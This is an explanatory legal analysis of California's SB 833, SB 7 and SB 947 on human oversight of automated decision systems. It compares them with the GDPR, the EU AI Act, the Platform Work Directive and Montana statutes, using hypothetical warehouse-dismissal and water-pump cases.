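# Human oversight of automated decisions as a legal duty: California's SB 833, SB 7 and SB 947 compared with EU and other law

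## What laws mean by human oversight of automated decisions

Human oversight is a general term for a legal duty to have a person monitor, approve, check, override or reconsider what a computer system does. Employers, public agencies and online platforms use software to score people and recommend decisions about them, and other software runs physical equipment such as pumps. Lawmakers in California, the European Union and elsewhere have responded by requiring a person to be involved, but the duties differ considerably. One law requires a person to agree before a machine acts, while another requires human involvement only if the affected person complains.

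Arguments for such duties usually start with the software's weaknesses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis for California legislators, cites biased or unrepresentative training data and inferences that people often cannot trace. The White House proposed a general remedy in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which states that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human alternative where appropriate. California's Legislature adopted the Blueprint's principles in 2023.

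State senator Jerry McNerney wrote all three California bills. SB 833 was about critical infrastructure that state agencies run, including water systems, and set no rules for the workplace. SB 7 and SB 947 were about employers who use software to help discipline or dismiss workers. Only SB 947 became law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It applies from 1 July 2027.

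### From data to action

All three bills define an automated decision system (ADS) in nearly the same words. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an ADS as software that produces a simple output, such as a score, category or recommendation, using artificial intelligence, machine learning, statistical models or data analysis. The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary decision and materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators, databases and some other everyday tools.

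Because the definition includes the word "assist", software that only advises a manager is still an ADS, even if a person makes the final decision. Adding that person may change how far the decision relies on the software. Sole reliance means that the output is the only basis for the decision, while primary reliance means that it is the main basis but not the only one. Both the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) and SB 947 attach duties to primary reliance, but neither defines it.

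In a hypothetical case, a warehouse employee carries a scanner that logs every item she picks. Software turns the logs into a weekly productivity score and compares it with a threshold. After her score has been below the threshold for three weeks, the software recommends dismissing her. Her supervisor opens a screen with her name, her score and the recommendation, and clicks "approve". The personnel system then ends her employment and sends a dismissal letter.

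Products that score workers already exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites two examples from the UC Berkeley Labor Center. WorkTime ranks office workers by productivity and distraction scores drawn from their computer activity, and Centrical ranks workers on measures such as task completion and accuracy. It is less clear how often a score leads directly to a dismissal. Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those said they let it make final decisions with no human input. Because this is a single survey cited by one side of a legislative debate, it is probably better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

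A law can require human involvement at almost any step in the warehouse sequence. Before the employer starts using the system, the law can require its maker to design it so that staff can understand and stop it. Once the system makes a recommendation, the law can require someone to look for evidence that supports it, or to make the decision afresh. It can also bar the personnel system from acting until someone agrees. After the letter has gone out, it can give the employee a right to have a person review the decision.

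In the other invented case, which involves no employee, a state water agency runs a system that reads tank levels, pressure and expected demand, and adjusts pumps and valves accordingly. The sequence is similar (data, forecast, proposed setting, movement of a valve), but all of it may take seconds. Such a system may not be an ADS, since a command to a pump is hardly a score that helps someone decide about a person. The last text of the infrastructure bill, in GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026), avoided this problem by also covering artificial intelligence systems, which it defined broadly enough to include software that influences a physical environment.

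The main difference between the two cases is how long a decision can wait. An employer can delay a dismissal for a day while someone reads the file, with little harm to the business. Water keeps moving while an operator thinks, so a delay may itself do damage. But an employer can also correct a mistaken dismissal by reinstating the worker and paying her lost wages, while no agency can recall contaminated water that people have already drunk. The argument for requiring a person's approval before the system acts is therefore stronger for the water system, but so is the objection that waiting for approval could do harm.

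### The legal forms

Prior approval means a person must agree to each action before the system carries it out. SB 833 would have made this the default for AI in state-run infrastructure.

SB 947 requires corroboration, which means that a person must find support for the system's output before an employer may use it in a decision. This is stricter than approval, which a person can give for any reason or none. The warehouse supervisor's click would satisfy a rule that required only approval, but it would not count as corroboration because a click provides no support for the output.

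A law can also require oversight to be built into the system, as the EU's AI Act does. The provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them. High-risk systems are those in listed areas such as employment or critical infrastructure. The deployer, which uses the system, must then assign suitable people to oversee it.

Some laws require a person to make certain decisions, even if software contributed to them. The EU's Platform Work Directive does this for dismissal, including deactivation, which cuts a worker off from the account they use to get work.

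Review on request happens last, when a person reconsiders a decision already made because the affected individual asks. It requires the least work from the decision-maker, since most people will not ask, and it doesn't help people who never learn that software was involved. A law may combine several forms of oversight. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists access to human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest decisions that affect working conditions among the Platform Work Directive's provisions.

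### A duty, or a way out of the rule

These forms describe where the person is placed in the decision process. Most of the comparison depends on the legal effect of that person's involvement, which is a separate matter.

Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on the warehouse score to dismiss a worker is legally required to have someone corroborate the decision. If that person cannot find support for the output, the employer may not use it.

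Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes the opposite approach. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions for listed cases such as contractual necessity or explicit consent. If an employer has a supervisor take a real part in a decision, the ban no longer applies to it, but the employer has not performed a duty to review the score.

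Both kinds of law therefore lead to disputes about what the supervisor actually did. Lawyers often frame the test as meaningful human involvement, which means participation that could change the outcome rather than a formal sign-off. The consequences differ, however. Suppose the supervisor could have stopped the dismissal but spent only two careless minutes on the file. Under an exit rule, that may be enough to remove any protection the ban gave the employee, though other employment law still applies. Under a duty to corroborate, it can still fall short, because the employer needs support for the output and may have none. If nobody looked at the file, the California employer has broken the law, but the European employer may not have if one of the listed exceptions covers the decision.

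An exit rule also gives companies a reason to add a person who does as little as possible. The less that person must do to count as human involvement, the less the rule constrains anyone. A duty also tempts companies to treat oversight as a formality, but a company that does so fails the duty rather than escaping it.

In practice, statutes mix the two. SB 947 also has an exemption, because an employer that gave the output only minor weight does not have to corroborate it. The law is still unusual in the United States. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), written shortly before the signing, says that no other state bans sole reliance on an ADS for discipline or termination, though some state rules attach obligations to primary reliance.

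The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the changes, interprets them as turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. If companies could justify exclusively automated decisions more easily, they would have less reason to add a person merely to avoid the ban.

### What the person is there to do

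Laws that require a human seldom state what the human is for. At least four purposes are plausible, and they call for different people.

One purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. For this, the reviewer needs the underlying data and some idea of how the system fails, and must resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts how the journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high marks from a hiring tool while reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. A reviewer would have spotted the problem within seconds by watching the recording, but not from her score alone. In the warehouse, a good reviewer for this purpose might be an analyst who has never met the employee but can see that her scanner lost its connection on two shifts.

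Human oversight can also serve to assign responsibility, so that a court, a regulator or the employee can identify someone who answers for the outcome. This role requires authority more than expertise. The analyst can spot a faulty scanner but probably cannot refuse to dismiss anyone, while a senior manager who knows nothing about scanners can refuse and answer for the decision. At the water agency, an operator on a night shift may be the best person to notice a wrong valve setting but a poor choice to bear the blame for a system that the agency's leadership bought.

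The affected person may also need a hearing. The same committee analysis describes cameras in delivery vans that penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some of them a bonus. The drivers knew what had happened, and anyone who listened to them could have learned it without technical skill. The warehouse employee may likewise know that her manager had asked her to train a new colleague that month, which no log records. For a hearing, she needs to be able to reach someone, preferably someone who did not make the original decision. This purpose mostly does not apply to the water system, because a valve adjustment does not single out an individual who could be heard.

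Reviewers also need discretion. Suppose the score is right, in that no scanner failed and she trained nobody. More accurate data still will not settle whether an employee with eleven good years and one bad month should lose her job. The reviewer needs to know the employer's policy and have the power to depart from it. The water agency faces similar choices, such as whether to let pressure fall in one district to protect supply in another. An engineer can work out the consequences, but somebody with a public mandate should choose between the districts.

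These purposes can conflict. The warehouse supervisor's knowledge of the employee's work helps with discretion, but it may also make the supervisor too close to her to give her a fair hearing. Independence helps a reviewer catch errors, but an outsider may lack the authority to act on them. SB 947 leans toward catching errors. The materials it suggests for corroboration, such as personnel files, work product and peer reviews, are useful for testing whether a score is accurate, but its text does not require the reviewer to hear the employee. The supervisor who clicks once may carry responsibility on paper but serves none of the other purposes.

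### Legal status in December 2026

Several of these rules are still changing. SB 833 passed the California Senate but stalled in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The Legislature adjourned on 31 August (California Employment Law Report, *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk*, 2026). California's existing privacy regulations on automated decisions give employees notice, access and opt-out rights (Fisher Phillips, *California governor vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*).

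The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to amendments to the AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties on high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in the National Law Review (July 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed so far. An early Council draft appeared to drop the Commission's proposed redesign of the article, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The Council settled its negotiating position in October, but the European Parliament still had to agree on its position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

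The Platform Work Directive required member states to write its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the only countries to meet the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans.

| Instrument | Place of the human | Status in December 2026 | Source |
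|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 833 | Approves AI actions in state-run infrastructure | Not law; committee held it on 13 August 2026 | GovBuddy |
| California SB 7 | Reviews the output before discipline, termination or deactivation | Not law; governor vetoed it on 13 October 2025 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| California SB 947 | Corroborates the output before discipline or termination | Law; applies from 1 July 2027 | GovBuddy |
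| California privacy regulations | Real involvement takes a decision outside the rules | In effect since 1 January 2026; some duties start later | Fisher Phillips |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real involvement takes a decision outside the ban | In force; amendments under negotiation | White |
| EU AI Act | Supervises high-risk systems designed for it | In force; high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | The National Law Review |
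| EU Platform Work Directive | Takes dismissal decisions; reviews other significant ones | Deadline passed on 2 December 2026; four states met it | Haász |

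## Human approval before an AI system acts: SB 833 and critical infrastructure

Senator McNerney argued for SB 833 by saying that state agencies had no standard approach to human oversight of AI in infrastructure. The bill failed, but its last version, dated 17 July 2025, is a fairly complete draft of a duty to get human approval before an AI system acts, and anyone who drafts a similar bill will face the same difficulties. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces that version as *California SB 833* (2025), without the words struck out of earlier drafts.

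### Which agencies and which systems

The duties applied to an "operator", meaning a state agency responsible for operating, managing, overseeing or controlling access to critical infrastructure. This excluded private companies and probably cities and local water districts, which together deliver most of California's electricity and tap water.

The word "overseeing" gives the bill an odd boundary. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates private power companies, so it may well have been an operator under the bill. If it used AI to check those companies' safety records, the bill might have applied to that tool but not to the AI a company used to run its own power lines. The state's grid operator is another awkward case. It used machine learning to forecast demand and was about to use AI to manage outages, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's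 July 2025 analysis of SB 833. But CalMatters reports that the grid operator is a nonprofit corporation under state law, and it's doubtful that such a corporation is a state agency.

The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems or assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on public health, safety or economic security. It listed sixteen sectors, including dams, health care, financial services and water. The definition also contained the words "but not unintended use", which look like a drafting error because two Assembly committees described the bill as including unintended use. A literal reading could have excluded a chemical store that the state could do without but that someone could use to poison a town.

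A "covered AI system" was any AI system or ADS that an operator used to operate, manage, oversee or control access to such infrastructure. The definition set no threshold for size or danger. The privacy committee's examples of AI at state agencies include traffic signals that adjust their own timing, cameras that detect wildfires, and highway patrol cameras that scan license plates. These systems vary widely in how much they do without human involvement.

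### What the agency had to do

By 1 July 2026, each operator with a covered system needed a "human oversight mechanism" under which a human monitored the system's operations in real time and reviewed and approved "any plan or action" the system proposed before it was carried out.

The monitoring duty had no exception, so if the water agency from the earlier example ran its pumps at three in the morning, somebody had to be watching then. However, the text did not expressly give that person the power to stop the system. That person could block a proposed action by refusing approval, but only while the system had to wait for approval.

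Each operator also had to designate at least one employee as "oversight personnel" to administer the mechanism. That employee had to take annual training, developed by the state's Department of Technology, in AI safety protocols and risk management. The bill did not require the people who monitored the system and approved its actions to take the training. An agency could have trained one manager at headquarters and left the approvals to control-room staff, who would understand the equipment but might know little about how the software fails.

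The bill would have required oversight personnel to assess the covered systems once a year. They would have evaluated the agency's compliance and the systems' performance and safety, identified any changes the oversight mechanism needed, and looked for risks, including any that could lead to mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage. A summary would have gone to the Department of Technology, but the bill did not authorize the department to reject it and set no penalty for breaking any of these duties. The employees who ran the mechanism would therefore have been the main judges of whether it complied.

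### 900 approvals an hour

Suppose the water agency's system proposes one pump or valve adjustment every four seconds, or 900 an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing an hour's worth of proposals takes 7.5 hours.

The agency would need at least eight reviewers on duty at any time. The work comes to 1,260 hours a week, or about 32 full-time employees, without allowing for breaks or holidays. For comparison, the state's Office of Emergency Services expected to need six full-time positions for everything SB 833 would require of it.

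Hiring more people would let the agency handle the volume, but each adjustment would still wait 30 seconds for approval. In that time the system proposes seven more, all calculated from readings that do not yet reflect the first. Eight people reviewing at once could easily approve settings that made sense separately but conflicted together. If the agency used a single reviewer, that person would have four seconds per decision, which is probably too little time to check anything.

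Approving plans rather than individual actions could avoid some of this. The system might propose a schedule for the next 15 minutes, with limits on pressure and flow, and an operator could then spend several minutes on each of the four schedules an hour. It is unclear whether SB 833 allowed this. "Any plan or action" most naturally covers the individual actions too, but an agency could fairly have argued that approving a schedule also approved the valve movements within it. That argument fails if a main bursts six minutes in and the system needs to do something that nobody has approved.

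### Who decides that approval is too disruptive

If oversight personnel determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation" of a covered system, as it could be for a fast system, the bill required the agency to review the system's actions periodically instead, to ensure accuracy and reliability.

The text did not define "substantially disruptive" or set how often a periodic review must happen, so hourly and yearly reviews could both arguably qualify. It left the decision to the agency's own employees, who did not have to give written reasons or get anyone else's agreement, and the switch to periodic review had no expiry date. These employees know the equipment, which is a reason to leave the judgment to them, but they also work for the agency that bought the system and wants it running.

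The pump system would almost certainly have operated under the exception rather than the rule. Prior approval would have changed little for a camera that flags smoke to a dispatcher, because a person already decides whether to send a fire engine. The state's fire agency, CAL FIRE, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in 2025 that it already used human oversight for its AI tools. Prior approval would have mattered most for systems that can act alone but whose actions can wait for approval, such as one that schedules the next day's releases from a dam.

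It is unclear how many such systems California's agencies run. The privacy committee cited a Department of Technology survey of 204 state bodies. Of the 198 that responded, none reported a "high-risk" ADS, which the committee found hard to reconcile with the agencies' broad use of AI. The survey's definition covered decisions with legal or similar effects, such as access to housing or credit, so it might not include a pump controller. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about a law that relies on agencies to classify their own systems.

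Periodic review is much weaker than prior approval because it catches an error, such as a bad valve setting, only after the system has acted. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that supported the bill, argued that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure", but periodic review would have allowed some trial and error. The monitoring duty would have remained, so SB 833 would in practice have required supervision of fast systems and approval for slower ones. A tighter draft might have kept prior approval for irreversible actions, even in fast systems.

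### What changed between drafts

SB 833 began in February 2025 as a statement that the Legislature intended to regulate later. The three versions that contain duties are in CalMatters' bill database.

| Provision | 26 March 2025 | 7 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors listed | Six, without water | The same six | Sixteen, with water |
| AI that needs oversight | Any AI an operator deploys | AI that could materially affect infrastructure | Any AI system or ADS used to run, oversee or control access to infrastructure |
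| Who can avoid prior approval | An existing, critical ADS that a pause would destabilize | Same | Any covered system for which approval is substantially disruptive |
| Duties left under the exception | No monitoring or approval | Same | Real-time monitoring and periodic review |
| Incident reports | None | Due within four hours to 14 days | None |

The first version of the exception was harder to get, but it also removed the monitoring duty. It did not cover new systems, so an agency that installed an AI pump controller after the law took effect would have had to approve all 900 actions an hour or leave the controller switched off. The July rewrite made the exception available to far more systems but required some continuing oversight. That seems a reasonable trade, although the test for using the exception became much vaguer.

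The larger loss was the incident-reporting duty, which McNerney added on 7 July and removed ten days later. According to the marked-up text on GovBuddy, the duty extended beyond state agencies to any entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure. It covered events in which AI contributed to a death, a serious injury, a disruption of more than an hour or a financial loss above $50,000, among other harms. An entity had four hours to report an ongoing urgent threat to public health or safety, 24 hours for a death or serious injury, 72 hours for a major disruption or data compromise, and 14 days for anything else. The penalty for not reporting was at most $500 for each seven days, a trivial sum for a utility. The four-hour deadline was also less strict than it appears, because it ran from the first business day that the entity knew of the event, so a failure on a Saturday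 might not have counted as detected until Monday.

TechNet, an industry group that led the opposition, objected that reports would give the state trade secrets and security details. It also argued that the deadlines would make companies concentrate on paperwork during an emergency. The privacy committee attributed the removal to concerns including possible conflicts with related bills.

Each report would have had to describe the state of human oversight at the time of the incident and how well it detected or prevented the harm. Without those reports, the final bill had no outside check on whether approval and monitoring caught anything. It kept a secrecy clause for records held by the Office of Emergency Services, even though agencies would now send their summaries to the Department of Technology.

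### Votes, costs and the end of the bill

No legislator voted against SB 833 itself in any recorded vote. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) lists a 37–0 vote on the Senate floor in June 2025 and a 15–0 vote in the Assembly's privacy committee in July. Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai supported the bill. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other technology trade groups opposed it, and the California Bankers Association opposed it unless amended. The objections the privacy committee published all concerned incident reporting, and the committee thought that removing incident reporting from the bill had met the opponents' main concern.

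The cost estimates rose as the bill moved through the Legislature. The Department of Technology expected to spend about $933,000 a year in the spring, but by August it expected $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million annually after that. The Office of Emergency Services estimated $4.6 million for the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards, while CAL FIRE could not give a figure. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the total for all agencies at possibly tens of millions of dollars a year, depending on how many agencies had covered systems and how much work each system needed. A more precise estimate was probably not possible, because the cost of approval depends on how many actions each system proposes and how many agencies would use the exception.

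The Assembly Appropriations Committee placed SB 833 on its suspense file, a list for bills with significant costs, on 20 August 2025. It postponed a hearing set for later that month, and the bill stayed on the file for almost a year. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records the result as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. The same list shows that SB 947 passed that day. By then SB 833's deadline for agencies, 1 July 2026, had gone by.

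### A second attempt, for utilities

By February 2026, McNerney had already introduced another bill, SB 1011, which would require human oversight when utilities used AI in electricity or gas infrastructure (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). Unlike SB 833, it covered private companies. Its sponsors were labor unions, including several that represent utility workers, according to a Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 1011*).

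The last text of the bill, in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), would have required the Public Utilities Commission to write standards by 1 January 2028, including requirements for human review and approval of AI uses that are high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally important. The commission could have decided where in a process a person's approval is useful, which would have avoided the worst of the 900-an-hour problem. Utilities would also have had to keep enough staff for "meaningful" review, which SB 833 never required.

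An earlier draft also required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information to evaluate the output, and authority to reject it without being penalized. It barred the utility from setting performance targets or designing the work in ways that made rejection impractical. Amendments on 18 May 2026 deleted all these conditions. Ten days later, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request.

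### Infrastructure rules in the EU and Montana

The EU AI Act also covers private operators, but fewer kinds of system. Point 2 of its Annex III treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, describe safety components as protecting people or infrastructure without being necessary for the infrastructure to function, and give a system for monitoring water pressure as an example.

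That makes the water agency's pump controller a difficult case. Software that closes a valve when pressure becomes dangerous is fairly clearly a safety component, but software that schedules pumps to save electricity may not be, even though a bad schedule could leave a district without water. SB 833 would have covered both if a state agency ran them, but not if a private company did.

SB 833 and the EU AI Act also require different oversight. The Act's design duty, in Article 14, does not require a person to approve each action. Oakland Privacy therefore overstated the similarity when it told legislators that real-time monitoring and approval of plans and actions was a basic premise of the EU law.

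McNerney's office said that SB 833 would be the first such law in the nation. Montana considered a related requirement the same year, in a bill that mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to test a plan for running the facility without AI. Unlike prior approval, this safeguard requires people to act only when something goes wrong, so it suits fast systems better.

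Legislators removed the shutdown duty before passing the act. The enacted version requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and that the policy consider a recognized framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. Even this duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The act does not define that term, so it is uncertain whether a valve adjustment would count.

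Montana did enact a human-review duty in a separate law on government use of AI. The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025) requires a public official or employee to review any recommendation or decision that an AI system produces for a state or local body if it could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges. The reviewer needs reasonable training in the uses and limits of AI and must be able to modify or reject the output. HB 178 describes a competent reviewer better than SB 833 did, but it would rarely apply to the operation of equipment such as pumps, and it does not specify whether the review must happen before the decision takes effect.

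## Human corroboration before discipline or dismissal: SB 7 and SB 947

An employer can usually postpone a dismissal for a day, so a law can require a person to review it first without the delays that made prior approval difficult for pumps. SB 7 and SB 947 both took this approach to discipline and termination. The bills share much of their wording but differ on what happens when the reviewer finds a problem.

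Under SB 7, an employer that relied primarily on an output had to have a human reviewer examine it and compile and review other relevant information, "if any". The final text (California Legislature, *CA SB7*, 2025) attached no consequence to the reviewer's findings. A reviewer at the warehouse could have looked for other information, found none and let the dismissal go ahead. Even if the reviewer had concluded that the score was wrong, the employer could still have used it.

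SB 947 requires corroboration instead. Section 1522(c) of the signed text on GovBuddy bars the employer from using the output if corroboration fails or if the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. On most other points, SB 947 is narrower than SB 7.

| Provision | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
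| Decisions that need a human check | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination |
| Notice before use | 30 days before a new system starts | None |
| Job applicants | Notice that the employer uses a system in hiring | None |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the only or main input | No limit |
| Human's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision |
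| If the check fails | No stated consequence | Employer may not use the output |
| Worker's own data | Copy of the last 12 months, once a year | A "meaningful, objective description" |
| Notice after the decision | Employer used a system | Employer relied primarily on it and a human corroborated it |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Shifts to the employer once use is shown |
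| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
| Federal work | Broad exemption for federal contractors | Aircraft development, defense, space and national security only |

The notice before use is probably the largest loss for workers. SB 7 required it to describe the decisions the system could affect, the kinds of data it used, who made it and any quotas it measured. The warehouse employee would have known that her scanner fed a weekly score and that a low one could get her dismissed. Under SB 947 she may first hear of the score when she is dismissed.

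Both bills also prohibited some uses of an ADS regardless of what a human reviewer found. An employer could not use one to break labor, safety or civil rights law, or to infer a protected status such as disability. The third prohibition, which concerns workers who exercise their legal rights, is narrower in SB 947. SB 7 would have stopped an employer from using an ADS to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" such workers, while SB 947 prohibits only using one to "predict and take adverse action" against them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups or locations where workers may organize. SB 947 seems to let an employer buy that index, as long as it doesn't use the system to punish anyone.

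### Why Newsom vetoed SB 7

Governor Newsom gave three main reasons for his veto of SB 7 in October 2025. He objected first to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". This objection had some merit, because the notice duty applied to pay, schedules, training and much else, and a program that proposed weekly shifts could have triggered it.

He also thought some of the restrictions were too broad, and singled out the one on customer ratings because he thought the ratings could be a valuable way to reward good employees. Finally, he shared McNerney's worry about discipline and dismissal but wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked, according to the part of his message that the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement quoted in April 2026.

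Deleting provisions from SB 947 could resolve the first two objections, but not the third. The committee's staff asked McNerney whether anyone had identified gaps in the privacy regulations that the new bill would fill. The regulations' main duties on automated decisions don't begin until 1 January 2027, so there was still no experience of them to assess when Newsom signed SB 947 in September 2026. He most likely changed his mind because provisions had been cut from the bill, though he may have had other reasons.

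### How SB 947 narrowed in 2026

McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026. It left out SB 7's requirements for notice before use and notice to job applicants, but in other ways it was tougher than that bill, which Newsom had vetoed. Employers needed an independent investigation whenever an automated system's output "assisted" a decision to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker, and workers could sue. The bill also banned software that predicted workers' behavior, limited the use of personal data to set pay, and kept the restriction on customer ratings that Newsom had specifically criticized.

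The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the investigation duty applied equally whether software informed 1% or 99% of a decision. McNerney gave way in the version of 22 April, in CalMatters' bill database, which changed the threshold for the duty from assistance by software to primary reliance on it, as in SB 7.

On 16 June he removed the bill's limits on pay-setting and customer ratings, along with workers' right to sue. The earlier version would have let a worker or the worker's union sue for damages without waiting for the state. Under the amended version, only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, such as the attorney general or a city attorney, could enforce the bill directly.

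The amendments of 21 August, nine days before the Assembly vote, changed the bill most. They replaced the independent investigation with corroboration, removed contractors and deactivation, dropped the remaining ban on predicting behavior, and postponed the start to 1 July 2027. They also made the Labor Commissioner's enforcement optional. The only significant change that day that favored workers was the new rule on the burden of proof. The Assembly passed the bill by 53 votes to 14, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 28 to 10.

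### Where "solely" ends

SB 947 prohibits an employer from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or dismiss someone. On a natural reading, this covers the warehouse dismissal, because the supervisor only clicked to accept the software's recommendation.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee took a narrower view of sole reliance in its June analysis, which CalMatters also reproduces. The committee reasoned that unless software can dismiss people automatically, a person has to interpret its output before acting on it. It found it hard to imagine a supervisor doing this without drawing on their own knowledge of the employee. If courts agree, the ban will cover little beyond fully automatic dismissals, and a supervisor who clicks to approve the software's output will be treated as relying on it primarily rather than solely.

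That seems too optimistic about supervisors. A supervisor responsible for 150 people across two shifts may know nothing about the employee beyond her score. But the committee's reading helps the employer less than one might expect, because an employer that relies primarily on the score must still corroborate it, and a supervisor who only clicked has not done so.

### Where "primarily" begins

The lower boundary matters more because an employer below it owes the employee neither corroboration nor notice, and the act does not define that boundary.

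Suppose the supervisor also knew that the employee had arrived late twice and that a colleague had complained about her. If the score carried 40% of the weight and the other two reasons 30% each, the score was the largest reason but accounted for less than half of the decision. A court could also ask whether the employer would have dismissed her without the score, but the answer wouldn't settle the matter, since the employer might not have dismissed her without the complaint either. Supervisors don't assign percentages, so a court will probably have to rely on documents and testimony about what they considered.

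The corroboration duty is harder to apply to software that selects people for scrutiny. Suppose the system flags 50 of the warehouse's 2,000 employees, and a human resources manager reads those 50 files and dismisses ten people for poor attendance. The manager's reason is unrelated to the scores, but none of the ten would have lost their jobs without the flag, and plenty of unflagged employees may have equally bad attendance. The act covers relying on an output "to make" a decision, so the corroboration duty probably doesn't apply to this employer. If the system flagged mostly older employees, those employees would have to turn to discrimination law.

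An employer could also try to get below the threshold by adding reasons. A supervisor might write "attitude" in a comment box next to the score. That word alone, without support, should not persuade an investigator that the score played a minor part. A well-documented reason might, but an employer that has one could probably have used it to corroborate the decision. The employer would still have a reason to argue that the score was secondary, because an employer below the threshold doesn't have to tell the employee about the software.

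### Corroborating a score with its own data

Section 1522(b)(2) does not require evidence from a separate source, although the word "corroborate" suggests otherwise. The reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other supporting information, such as a personnel file or a witness interview. Since either is allowed, the scanner logs behind the warehouse score appear to be enough.

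This was new in August. The June text still required an independent investigation, and the Judiciary Committee thought an employer would at least have to point to some evidence besides the output. That was a fair reading of that text, but it does not reliably describe the signed act.

Checking the logs would still help a reviewer find errors. The score might show only a low weekly average, but the logs for the two shifts when the employee's scanner lost its connection would show hours with no scans at all, and the reviewer ought to ask why. The reviewer could also find that the software counted another employee's shift as hers or divided by the wrong number of hours.

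They are much less useful when the problem lies in what the employer measured. If her manager had asked her to train a new colleague, the logs would accurately show that she had picked fewer items. If her scanner missed one item in ten all month, the logs would miss the same items. A reviewer could add up every entry, reach the software's total and "corroborate" a wrong or unfair score. Only a different source, such as the manager, the colleague or a count of packed orders, would reveal the mistake.

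The output is still different from the data behind it, so a supervisor who only rereads the score has not used either of the permitted sources. Running the software again should not count either, because the act requires a human to corroborate the decision. At a minimum, someone probably has to open the logs and compare them with the score.

Enforcers could argue that section 1522(c) requires more, because it refers to an output that is "incomplete" or "misleading", and a score that ignores a week of training is arguably both. But the employer is barred from using the output on those grounds only if the reviewer has concluded that they apply, and a reviewer who never asks about training will not reach that conclusion. The act also sets no minimum for the reviewer's time, expertise or independence, so the supervisor who made the original decision could also corroborate it.

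The text is also inconsistent about what needs support. Section 1522(b)(2) requires the reviewer to corroborate the decision, while section 1522(c) concerns whether the employer can corroborate the output. If the score is wrong but the employee has missed nine shifts without explanation, her attendance supports a dismissal but not the score. Under section 1522(c), the employer would have to drop the score and decide whether to dismiss her for her attendance alone.

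### What the employee learns

If the employer relied primarily on the score, it must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her of the dismissal. The personnel system's standard letter would not be enough. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the score and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also tell her whom to contact and that retaliation is illegal.

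She can then ask for a description of her own data. Until August she would have received more, including a copy of up to 12 months of data, the output itself, any corroborating evidence, the name of the product and any impact assessments. Business groups had objected that this could expose confidential investigations and trade secrets. The description is less useful for finding mistakes than thousands of scan records, though it may be easier to read. "Items scanned per hour over three weeks" could be an objective description of her data, but it would not tell her that two shifts were blank. Privacy law may give her a better way to get the records if her employer is large enough to be covered.

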